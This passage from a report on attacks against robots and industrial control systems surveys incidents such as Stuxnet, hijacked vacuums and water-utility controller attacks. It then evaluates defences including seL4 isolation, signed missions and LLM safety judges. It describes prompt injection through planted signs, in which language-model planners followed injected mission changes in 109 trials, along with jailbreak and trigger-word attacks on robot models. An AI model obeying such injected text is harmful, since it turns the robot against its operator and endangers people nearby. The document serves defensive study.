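Over about two months Boden interfered at least 46 times and released around 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. An engineer traced the false messages to station 14, went there and found it working normally. He then gave the real station a new number, so any later message from number 14 had to be fake. In April police stopped Boden's car and found the equipment inside, and a court later sentenced him to two years in prison. The radio link did not require a password, so cancelling one when he left the contractor would not have helped.

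The tram points in Łódź, Poland, had the same weakness. In January 2008 a 14-year-old boy studied the tracks and then switched the points with a converted television remote control. Four trams derailed, injuring twelve people. According to press reports, transport staff suspected interference when a driver tried to turn right and the tram went left. Its rear car jumped the rails and hit another tram.

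The Stuxnet worm, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2009. It spread through USB sticks and unpublished Windows flaws until it reached computers running Siemens control software. There it logged in to the software's database with a password that Siemens had built into every copy. That password had been on a public web forum since 2008. Even after the worm was discovered, Siemens did not advise customers to change the password, because doing so could disrupt their plants.

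While Stuxnet altered the speed of the centrifuges, it replayed earlier, normal readings to the operators. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found the worm in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting.

The clearest recorded attack on household robots came in May 2024, when strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard broken noises from his vacuum and saw in the app that somebody was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon began to move again and shouted racist abuse in front of his family. Another hijacked vacuum chased a dog in Los Angeles.

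Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries usernames and passwords stolen from other services. That would explain how the intruders logged in, but the camera also had its own PIN. In December 2023 the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown that only the phone app checked this PIN, so anyone who contacted the server without the app could bypass it. Subaru made the same mistake by putting a second login check in the visitor's browser.

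### Pumps, valves and wind farms

Most recorded attacks on machines in the past two years have hit industrial equipment. A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that switches pumps, valves and motors according to a stored program. Many date from a time when only people inside the building could reach them.

In April 2025 somebody opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, western Norway. About 500 extra litres of water per second ran out for four hours before anyone noticed. The river channel could carry far more, so the water did no damage. The dam's operator suspected a weak password on a control panel reachable over the internet. A video of the panel appeared on Telegram with the mark of a pro-Russian group, and in August the head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

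On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, as well as a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported that they came in through internet-facing firewalls whose remote-access accounts did not require a second proof of identity. Several kinds of equipment behind the firewalls still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded damaged firmware onto some controllers, which then could not start. Grid operators lost contact with the farms that day, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software stopped a program meant to erase the computers.

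According to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and others, 2026), Iranian-affiliated groups have disrupted industrial controllers in the United States since at least March 2026. They used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to poorly configured controllers over the internet, copied the stored programs and altered or deleted parts of them. At one site the altered program still did its normal job, but an added part overrode the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits. The intruders also falsified the information on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without warning.

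On 26 and 27 July 2026, a cyberattack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that the town of Braham temporarily lost its treatment plant and asked residents to use less water, while Plymouth ran water towers and sewage pumps by hand after communications with them failed. Utilities in at least seven states had reported similar incidents by 30 July, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Some had flooding, and others lost water pressure, which can allow untreated groundwater to seep into the pipes.

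The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses, switched on the password feature and chose the passwords themselves. Where the owner had never turned that feature on, the attackers needed no password to get in and could set one that locked the owner out. Operators noticed because they could no longer see or control their equipment. In response, CISA (2026) urged utilities to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible.

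The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims. An attacker who works out how to attack one town's network can reuse the method on the next. This has much the same effect as a fleet-wide secret, even if every town has a different password or none.

Accounts of the harm in Minnesota disagree. SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* mentions reports of boil-water notices, whereas Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) states that no city had asked residents to change how they used drinking water. The second account seems more accurate, because the state's IT agency said on 28 July that it knew of no active requests of that kind. However, "no city" is too strong, since Braham asked residents to save water.

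The number of victims is also uncertain. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that more than 30 Minnesota systems lost control of equipment, but the state had confirmed only that the attack affected them and was still working out how many were disrupted. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA later counted more than 100 exposed American water systems targeted in July, most often through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. That count may include failed attempts.

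Officials had not named a culprit in the days after the attack. The security company Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, because the pattern matched its earlier attacks on small utilities. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but contained no direct evidence of its involvement. Changing a password on an exposed controller takes little skill, so the method is weak evidence of who was responsible.

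### A company's own AI tool

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own, and argued that hijacking it was the only new step, since the others needed no AI.

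No machine moved in this case, but a hijacked AI tool is a confused deputy, like a robot that obeys a stranger's sign. A software agent that obtains a working credential is also a third party, just as a human thief would be.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Swenson knew about the intruder because his vacuum made noises and then shouted at him. Someone who quietly watched through the camera might still be watching without his knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 intruders watch silently and 10 cause a disturbance, and that owners notice 1% of the silent ones and 90% of the others. The record would then contain one silent intrusion and nine noisy ones, even though 100 of the 110 were silent.

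Industrial cases have the same bias. Boden's early interference looked like faulty equipment, and operators at the plant Stuxnet attacked saw normal readings. The FBI lists internet addresses that the Iranian-affiliated group used to contact American controllers as early as January 2025, fourteen months before the earliest disruption in the joint advisory. Some of that early contact may have been harmless scanning, but the gap suggests that an intruder can be present long before anyone reports damage.

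*SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reports that there had been no major, publicly documented attacks on humanoid robots as of August 2025. This is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids were in use, most of them in laboratories, and owners often have no log that would reveal an intruder.

Other records make the opposite error and count demonstrations as attacks. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) classifies Makris's remote control of a mower as an incident that directly led to harm, based on reasoning marked as AI-generated. The entry puts the researcher in the mower's path, but the person there was the journalist, Hollister, who had chosen to lie in it. VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots, says it tracked more than 20 "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months.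 Because that total combines the two, it does not show how many robots were attacked.

### What the flaw databases count

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. VicOne helped to build it, and CTFtime, a website about hacking competitions, describes the community's Robotic Hacking Village as the work of researchers from VicOne's laboratory. VicOne gains if robot makers worry about security, but the records are public, so others can check them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first results, based on data up to 16 November.

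| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79% |
| Robot flaws usable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 50% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgment | 81 of 255 | 32% |

The first row covers all the assessed records, fewer than a quarter of which concern robots specifically. Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware. Another 229 presumably need an attacker who can already run something on the computer, a common category in severity scoring. The second row is more useful for judging robots. About two thirds of their known flaws lack the kind of obstacle that stops a casual intruder, although an attacker may still have to get onto the right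 network first.

The figure for fixes is a minimum, because a manufacturer may repair a flaw without saying so. For AI software, the database has evidence of a fix in 90% of cases. Part of that gap may exist because corrected AI code is often public, rather than because robot makers are slower to repair flaws.

A fix also protects an owner only after somebody installs it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked tens of thousands of websites after a fix for a serious flaw came out in October 2026. Where a hosting company updated the software for its customers, 96% of the sites showed a fixed version within two days. On cloud servers, where each owner installs updates, only 13% did, rising to 23% after two weeks. Some of those servers may have had repairs that IPinfo could not see. Robot owners are unlikely to be quicker than server owners,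 unless the robot updates itself.

The number of known flaws depends on how hard people look for them. IPinfo reports that the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, about four times its 2025 average. AI tools have made flaws much easier to find, so this increase does not mean that software became four times worse. The same will probably happen with robots next. A steep rise in known robot flaws in 2027 would not by itself show that robots are getting less secure.

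Sabouri's survey compares the security of six commercial four-legged robots using public documents and published flaws, which Sabouri acknowledges may not reflect what the manufacturers actually built. This method favours makers whose robots researchers have not tested, because those robots have no known flaws.

Counts of known flaws are an imperfect guide to attacks in the water industry. The security company Securin examined 236 suppliers of water equipment, according to TechRadar. Advantech had the most critical flaws, yet none of them was in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Unitronics had only two relevant advisories, but attackers compromised at least 75 of its controllers between November 2023 and January 2024 through default or missing passwords. Securin also found 20 exploited flaws that were missing from the government's catalogue, so the catalogue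 is an imperfect measure of attacks too. Securin sells services for finding such weaknesses, but the Unitronics figure comes from government advisories.

Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* announced an earlier list of robot flaws, which the company opened with more than 280 entries. In a discussion of the same title on the ROS community's forum, one developer asked whether the statistics should include faults in code used only for testing, which never runs on robots that are sold. Another asked why robots needed a separate database when the CVE catalogue already listed many of their flaws.

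### Scores that leave out the stairs

Physical harm is one good reason for a separate database. The usual severity score measures how much an attacker can read, change or make unavailable, so it treats stopping a motor as a loss of availability, whether the motor turns a desk fan or supports someone wearing an exoskeleton on a staircase. The current version of the scoring system, published in 2023, lets analysts record a danger to people, but in optional parts of the rating that don't affect the basic score, which is the one catalogues usually print.

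Alias Robotics designed a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System that takes safety into account. Safety is hard to score because the danger depends on where the robot is, which the analyst writing the entry cannot know. A fair method might be to rate the worst plausible use, but this would push many robot flaws towards the top of the scale and make it harder to choose which to repair first.

### Scans of the internet and surveys of developers

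Researchers can also search the internet for machines that respond to anyone who connects. The early results for robots are now mainly of historical interest. In 2017 the security company Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano found 28 industrial robots directly exposed, along with more than 80,000 industrial routers, of which over 5,000 required no login. DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues found more than 100 exposed systems running the first version of ROS (*Scanning the Internet for ROS*, 2018). Some were simulators and others appeared to be real robots. With permission, the researchers accessed the camera of a robot in an American university laboratory and moved the robot. Support for that version ended in 2025.

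*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a later scan for DDS, the messaging standard underlying ROS 2, that found more than 600 exposed services in 34 countries. DDS also runs in vehicles, hospitals and military equipment, so probably far fewer of these services belonged to robots.

These scans can find only machines that accept connections from outside. A home vacuum connects out to its manufacturer's broker, and the home router hides it from scans. A scan of the public internet would probably have found almost none of the Shark devices whose messages tokay0 saw on the broker.

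Scans are better at measuring whether owners respond to a warning. Securin counted 791 MicroLogix 1400 controllers still online on 17 November 2026, almost four months after the water attacks that targeted that model. TechRadar reports that the security company Forescout found seven in ten exposed units connected through mobile networks, often with modems that contractors had installed without documenting them, so a utility may not know it has a modem to disconnect.

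Surveys of robot developers are older and less reliable. Mayoral-Vilches's thesis includes surveys of people who work with ROS, the drone software PX4 and industrial robots, as well as one at a European robotics conference in 2020. In the ROS survey, roughly three quarters of respondents thought they had not invested enough in security, and about a quarter said their organisation had invested at all. People who care about security are more likely to answer these surveys, so practice in the whole field may have been worse. Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, helped fund the research.

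IOActive (2026), a security consultancy, compared the robots it examined in 2017 with the mower, exoskeleton and window cleaner that CAI tested. It found the same gaps in both groups: network services without a login, unencrypted communication and unsigned updates. These mistakes persist, but the comparison does not show that the whole industry has failed to improve, because the products differ and the three newer ones are fairly cheap.

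### Where attackers and researchers get in

Set side by side, the recorded attacks and the demonstrations overlap only partly.

| Way in | Recorded attacks | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No password, or a factory, weak or reused one | American water controllers, Polish wind and solar farms, Ecovacs vacuums, probably the Norwegian dam | Vision 60, Hookii mower |
| A wireless signal with no proof of who sent it | Maroochy pumps, Łódź trams | Exoskeleton, window cleaner |
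| One credential for a whole product | Stuxnet | UniPwn, Yarbo mowers |
| No check of who owns the machine | None of these cases | DJI Romo, Shark vacuums, UniBLEed |
| An AI model or tool turned against its operator | Binance | Printed signs, planted trigger words |

Of the attacks on machines, only Stuxnet is known to have relied on unpublished software flaws. The rest succeeded mostly through passwords, exposed connections and radio or infrared signals that anyone could imitate. Researchers' demonstrations usually take more ingenuity, partly because a simple finding, such as a pump with no password, is unlikely to earn them a conference talk. Attackers have no reason to look for a memory error when a machine is left unprotected.

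Databases of flaws are a poor guide to this kind of attack. If an owner never sets a password, or a contractor connects a controller to an unprotected modem, the product itself may have no flaw to register. The counts can therefore leave out the most common way into the industrial machines in these cases.

The empty cell for ownership checks is harder to interpret. Criminals may see little profit in taking over other people's vacuums. Attacks may also have happened without reaching the public record, because an intruder who uses a valid account on a manufacturer's server leaves traces only in the manufacturer's logs.

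A published demonstration may also help attackers. Giese and Luedtke gave their talk on the Ecovacs PIN about five months before intruders made the vacuums shout, although nobody has shown that the intruders learned of the weakness from the talk.

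## Tests of technical safeguards

A password chosen by the owner costs nothing and would have stopped many of the recorded attacks on water pumps and wind farms. The takeovers that researchers demonstrated need stronger remedies, because DJI's broker and Unitree's cloud gave strangers access after a valid login. Such remedies exist, but the evidence for them is uneven. A professional team spent six weeks trying to break one of them, while others have been tested only on a handful of cases written by their own designers.

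### Identity and ownership

A robot can prove its identity without sending its private key. The broker sends the robot a new random number each time, and the robot's secure chip signs it with the key. The broker then checks the signature with the matching public key, which the factory recorded when it made the robot. A recording of an earlier answer fails because it was signed for a different number. The smart-home devices that Ganiuly and colleagues tested had no such step, so they accepted copied proofs of identity from another computer.

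As the Shark vacuum case showed, giving each robot its own key limits the damage from a stolen key only if the server also checks, on every request, which robot the key belongs to. The check requires only a rule on the server, but the keys require a chip in each robot and a factory step to create and record them. An intruder who has broken into a robot can still use its chip, and someone using an employee's account can bypass both safeguards.

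Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft that nobody notices. A thief who copies a token at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is six months for a token that lasts a year and half an hour for one that lasts an hour. The owner's phone renews the token with a longer-lived secret, which it can keep in secure hardware. A thief who steals that secret can renew the token too, so the company should also watch for two devices using the same secret. But a robot or phone that stays offline for longer than the token's lifetime has to log in again. Expiry would not have affected Azdoufal, who used his own token.

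### Signed updates

A valid signature shows that an update came from the manufacturer, but old releases have valid signatures too. Laflamme and Peng gained access to their Go2 by loading an older firmware version on which UniPwn still worked. A robot can prevent this by keeping a counter in its chip that can only increase and refusing any release with a lower number. The owner then cannot go back to an older version if the new one is worse, and researchers lose a useful way to gain access.

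Two cases from ordinary computing show how software signing can fail to protect users. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had altered its network-management product before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version, which carried a genuine signature. In 2023 a ransomware group published private keys that the computer maker MSI used to sign firmware for dozens of its products. A company can replace a leaked key on its own servers in a day, but a product with the matching public key fixed in its chip will continue to accept firmware signed with the leaked one.

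Uptane, an update system designed for cars, requires two signatures made with different keys. One key stays offline and signs the software, while an online server uses the other to sign instructions for which vehicle should install which file. An intruder who takes over the online server can choose among genuine releases but cannot create a new one. Uptane would not have helped SolarWinds, because the attackers altered the code before the company signed it.

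### Secured ROS 2

The security tools for ROS 2, known as SROS2, give each program in a robot a certificate and a signed list of the topics on which it may publish or subscribe. When two programs first connect, they check each other's certificates and lists and agree on keys. With the usual settings, they then encrypt their messages and add a code that reveals any alteration. If an intruder takes over the camera program, the wheel controller ignores its movement commands, because the camera program's list doesn't include the topic for those commands.

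Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, found that protecting messages lowers throughput and adds delay. Protection adds roughly 40 bytes to each message, nearly doubling a 48-byte speed command, but even a slow network can carry the extra bytes. Video requires much more processing, because a colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels takes 921,600 bytes and 30 pictures a second come to about 28 million. A processor core with built-in encryption circuits might handle a billion bytes a second, and would spend about 3% of its time on the video. A cheap core without them might handle 50 million, and would spend more than half its time. The program that receives the video has to do the same work again. These speeds are only illustrative, but the processing load is a reason a developer might leave the protection off for cameras.

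Researchers have also found weaknesses in the design. White, Caiazza and colleagues showed in 2019 that programs exchanged their permission lists unencrypted when they first connected, so someone listening on the network could work out which programs communicate with each other. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote a formal model of the system, used a program to search it for violations and found four flaws. They confirmed on simulated and physical robots that the flaws could give an attacker unauthorized access or confidential information. The ROS 2 developers accepted the findings.

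Careless handling of keys may be a bigger danger than any of the four. The tools create a master key that can issue certificates for the whole robot, and they store it in the same folder as the robot's own keys. The official guidance is to keep the master key off the robot. If a developer copies the entire folder to the robot, anyone who later breaks in can issue new identities.

Gong and colleagues list a tampered SROS2 package among the supply-chain risks for robots in their survey. *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (2025) demonstrates such an attack on a small self-driving test car. The altered package copied the car's keys as the developer created them, and anyone with the copies could send false driving commands that the other programs accepted as genuine. The security of ROS 2 also depends on the operating system, because an intruder with root access can read the key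 files of every program on that computer.

### Attackers on board a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether a system can remain safe after an intruder has taken over part of it. Its programme for high-assurance military software, HACMS, used a small quadcopter and then the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. The helicopter has two main computers, a mission computer that communicates with the ground station and runs the camera, and a flight computer that controls the aircraft. In 2013, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the makers of the seL4 kernel, a team of hired attackers gained enough control of the helicopter in its original form to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

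The defenders then rebuilt the mission computer's software around seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and decides which program may use which memory and which device. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes how the defenders divided the computer into two partitions, one for the code that communicates with the ground station and the flight computer, and one for the camera software, which ran on an ordinary copy of Linux with its flaws left in place. Engineers also generated the flight computer's code from specialised languages that produce proof obligations along with the program.

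DARPA's *HACMS* case study reports that the attackers first had six weeks to break in from outside and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the camera partition, but they could not get out of it. Finally, they repeated the attempt in flight with two test pilots on board. The seL4 article dates a flight of this kind to February 2017 and adds that the attack came from malicious camera software and from a virus on a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. The attackers compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its planned course.

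Several proofs support this result. A computer has checked that the seL4 kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of C behave exactly as their specification says. Further proofs show that no component can gain more authority than the access policy gives it, or change data the policy doesn't let it change. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a component could gain authority it shouldn't have. The seL4 proofs settle that question for one kernel, whose designers chose its rules with such proofs in mind. The kernel also uses capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem.

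The guarantee holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, the component that checks the ground station's messages is correct, and that component's key stays secret. The proofs do not cover timing channels, in which one program learns something about another from how long operations take, and the designers did not address radio jamming. A configuration mistake would also break the isolation. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and permissions, so the team wrote tools that generate the configuration from a diagram and prove that the two match.

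DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition, but this is true only if those conditions hold. The flight test was useful because, unlike a proof, it could have exposed a false assumption. The attackers also began with a foothold and were independent of the people who built the defence, so this is stronger evidence than exists for any other safeguard here.

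The quadcopter team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code. The original seL4 proof took roughly 20 person-years, but later users can reuse both the kernel and its proof. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, and the test pilots noticed no difference in how it flew. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 into its mission software for unmanned aircraft.

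Isolation has two limits that matter for household robots. The attackers still controlled the camera partition, and the camera is the main worry for someone with a robot vacuum in the bedroom. Isolation also cannot stop a harmful command that arrives through a permitted channel. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who has compromised the ground station and some of the aircraft's software, and adds a monitor that checks commands during flight. A robot with a language model as its planner is in a similar position, because the planner must be able to send movement commands and a printed sign may influence which ones it sends.

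### A signed mission in a hospital

AuthGuard-R is a check between a robot's planner and its motors. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) give the example of a hospital robot that an operator asks to carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30.

Before the robot moves, software turns the request into a structured mission that specifies the robot, the package, the starting point, the destination, the permitted corridor, the sensors the robot may use and the deadline. The mission doesn't allow the robot to enter private offices, record video or go to any other station. The operator reads this version on a screen and signs it with a private key. If the request is ambiguous, for example because it gives the destination only as "the office", the software has to ask the operator which office is meant.

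On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, out of date or planted. The language model treats it as a new instruction and plans a safe route to Station 103.

The system labels each piece of information with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, a camera, a microphone or the model itself. It may use information from a camera to describe the surroundings but not to change the mission. The system also converts each step of the plan into a fixed form with separate fields for details such as action, object, destination and speed. It rejects any step with a missing or unclear field instead of guessing.

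The authorization gate then compares the step with the signed mission. It checks the signature, the deadline, the robot's identity and whether the mission has already finished, and then compares every field. The destination is Station 103 and the operator signed for Station 101, so the gate rejects the step. The robot can stop and ask, and if the station really has closed, the operator can sign a new mission. A step that passes goes on to the safety gate, and the motors receive the command only if both gates accept it.

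In this example, the gate's decision depends mainly on comparing destinations, so it would have refused Station 103 even if the label had been wrong. The labels matter more when the mission depends on something the robot has to observe, such as a low battery that permits it to return to base.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker with full control of the planner can get an unauthorized step past the gate only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same digital fingerprint. The proof assumes that the gate's code is correct, the robot locates itself correctly, and the fixed form accurately describes what the robot will do.

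A later test ran 240 attacks on two language models, using text from a sign, a voice or a note to try to change the mission. In half of the attacks, another copy of the model rewrote the text after seeing how the planner responded.

| Planner | Attack text | Planner followed the change | Gate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten by a model | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
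| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten by a model | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners followed the injected change in 109 trials, and the gate blocked all 109 steps. These trials repeated a few comparisons many times, which adds little evidence because the gate's fixed rules always give the same result for the same step. One of the six kinds of attack, which tried to make the robot use a tool or sensor outside its mission, failed against both planners in all 40 attempts, so the live trials never tested the gate on it.

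There is even less evidence that the gate lets legitimate work through. It accepted all seven harmless steps in a separate set of hand-written tests, but at the usual 95% level, that result is compatible with a gate that wrongly refuses up to about a third of legitimate steps. In the same set, the gate refused 11 unauthorized steps that a simple safety check had accepted. The researchers had written those steps to be physically safe, so the test confirms that a step can be safe without being authorized, but it doesn't measure how often a real safety gate would miss a hijacked mission.

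The gate failed in one trial because a mission allowed the robot to return to base without requiring that its battery be low. An injected message sent the robot back, and the gate accepted the step because the mission permitted it. When the researchers added the condition and replayed the step, the gate refused it. In a hospital, a similar omission might leave a nurse waiting for medicine.

No robot moved in any of these trials, and the researchers did not measure delays. They plan to connect the gate to a simulator and to ROS 2. The gate also cannot ensure that a robot completes its task. An attacker can stop a delivery by putting up enough false notices to keep the planner asking for new instructions.

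### Gates that judge harm

Many gates check whether a plan is dangerous rather than whether anyone approved it. One example is RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a group that includes the creators of RoboPAIR, the jailbreak attack on robots. RoboGuard uses a separate language model, which never sees the attacker's text, to turn general safety rules into precise ones for the robot's current surroundings. If the map shows a person standing in a doorway, for example, a rule against hitting people becomes a rule against entering that part of the room. Conventional software then checks the plan against these rules and changes it where it breaks them.

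In experiments, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to under 3%. An attacker with full knowledge of the guard succeeded 5.2% of the time. The guard relies on its map, so it does not protect a person who is missing from it. Each new situation also requires another call to a language model.

*PROTEA*, from the Binghamton University team behind the trigger-word attack, relies entirely on a language model to judge whether a robot's plan is safe. It is meant to catch harm that no single step reveals, such as when a robot puts medicine in a cardboard box and later throws the box away. Each action looks harmless if the judge doesn't know about the other. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, checks the plan one step at a time, and, after each step, has a model update a record of where everything is.

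The researchers built a test set from 750 ordinary household plans and 91 harmful behaviours, some of them spread through a plan with five or more harmless steps in between. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Alarms that were right, whole plan | Alarms that were right, step by step |
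|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 92% | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86% | 86% | 96% | 75% |
| Grok-3-mini | 96% | 95% | 93% | 69% |

For these three models, checking step by step caught no more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. The models flagged a robot for walking towards a bin before it had thrown anything away, and for discarding clean towels. Three other models had missed far more harmful plans with the simple method. Phi-4 caught only 51% and Mixtral 53%, and checking step by step improved both considerably. A robot maker would probably do better to choose a stronger judge than to add step-by-step checking to a weak one.

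Even the model with the best precision in the table, GPT-OSS-120B shown the whole plan, would raise mostly false alarms in a real home, where attacks are rare. If the test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, the model flagged about 3.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one plan in 1,000 is harmful, 1,000 plans would produce about 33 false alarms and usually one correct alarm, and an owner would probably soon stop reading them.

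Neither system would help in the hospital example, because the robot's definition of harm covers only kitchen and corridor hazards, not medicine delivered to the wrong station. AuthGuard-R has the opposite weakness and will enforce a dangerous mission if the operator has signed it.

Chang and colleagues studied how a robot can tell a genuine warning sign from a false one, a problem that a signed mission mostly avoids. They tested six existing defences and found that all made the robot ignore too many legitimate signs. Their own design uses different models to read the scene and to make decisions, with one acting as a neutral judge of how reliable the text is. It kept more than 95% of the helpful signs and let through about 3% of the misleading ones. That is a good result for signs that look out of place, but the judge works only from pixels, so a well-made copy of the hospital's own "closed"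 notice should pass as easily as the original.

### When the safety gate is the weak point

Chepuri and Srivastava's guarantee about safe movement assumes that the safety gate works. On a humanoid, part of that gate is often a safety filter, which compares each movement command with the distance to nearby obstacles and adjusts it if the robot is getting too close. In *Not an Accident* (October 2026), Bao, Li and colleagues showed that all seven filter designs they tested could fail. An ordinary extra request, harmless by itself, could leave the robot in a posture from which its next task ended in a collision. They reproduced one case for each filter on a real Unitree G1.

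The filters account only for the present moment, so they can steer the robot away from one obstacle and into a position with no safe way out. They also rely on a setting for how sharply the robot should back away. If it is too low, the arm can't slow down in time, and if it is too high, the required correction is more than the motors can deliver. In the case the researchers studied most closely, raising the setting prevented the collision, but raising it beyond a certain value caused the collision again.

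The attacker in these tests knew the filter's settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's next task. The tests on the real robot involved only its upper body and a single fixed obstacle. Bao and colleagues say that they cannot estimate how often such situations arise in practice, and they chose scenes in a way that guaranteed a failure existed. The finding still matters for anyone who treats a safety filter as a guarantee. Bao and colleagues suggest that a robot refuse new requests while it has a job in progress. This is easy to do but would make a hospital robot less useful. An authorization gate could enforce the rule by requiring a separate signed mission for a visitor's request.

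### Physical limits

An emergency stop is reliable when it works without software. On a well-designed machine, pressing the button opens a switch in the motors' power circuit. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, requires an emergency stop to cut the motors' power, either at once or after a controlled halt. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The stop that Makris described on Yarbo's mower would fail this test.

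Bao and colleagues point out that an ordinary emergency stop, or a jump to a fixed recovery pose, can make a humanoid fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Such a robot has to sit down before it loses power, which requires software. One compromise would be a small separate controller that only lowers the robot, and a timer that cuts the power a few seconds later whatever the controller does. An intruder might still make the robot fall, but could not keep it moving after the timer cut the power.

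Separate safety equipment also has to be out of intruders' reach in practice. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia got into the controllers used only to shut the plant down in an emergency. A physical key on each controller could have blocked changes to its program, but staff had left the keys in the programming position. The intrusion was discovered after the controllers shut the plant down unexpectedly.

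Limits on force and speed reduce the harm from any bad command, including one from the owner. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, treats a collision as one mass striking another through a spring. At the moment of greatest force *F*, the energy of the impact, ½*μv*², has all gone into the spring, which then holds *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

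*v* = *F* / √(*μk*),

where *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *μ* combines the moving masses of robot and person. For a blow to the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a brief peak of 280 newtons. If the moving part of the robot's arm weighs 10 kilograms, *μ* is 8 kilograms and the limit is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second. That is a slow arm, and the lost speed is the price.

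The limit protects people only if an intruder cannot raise it. Anyone with root access can change a value stored on the main computer. A motor's force depends on its current, so force can also be limited by capping the current in the motor's own circuit board, and this cap is much harder to remove. The formula also assumes a blunt surface, so it does not cover a knife in the gripper, and a robot moving gently can still unlock a door.

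A robot that works offline is not exposed to the manufacturer's servers, the broker or anyone who can reach them. DJI's Local Data Mode and Narayanan's repaired vacuum suggest that a robot can clean a floor without the internet. The owner can no longer control the robot from outside the home and loses remote repair and automatic updates, so known flaws may stay open for longer. Attackers nearby can still reach it through Bluetooth and the home Wi-Fi. Updates can be installed from a USB stick, but one of the attacks on DARPA's helicopter also used a USB stick.

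### Approval by several people

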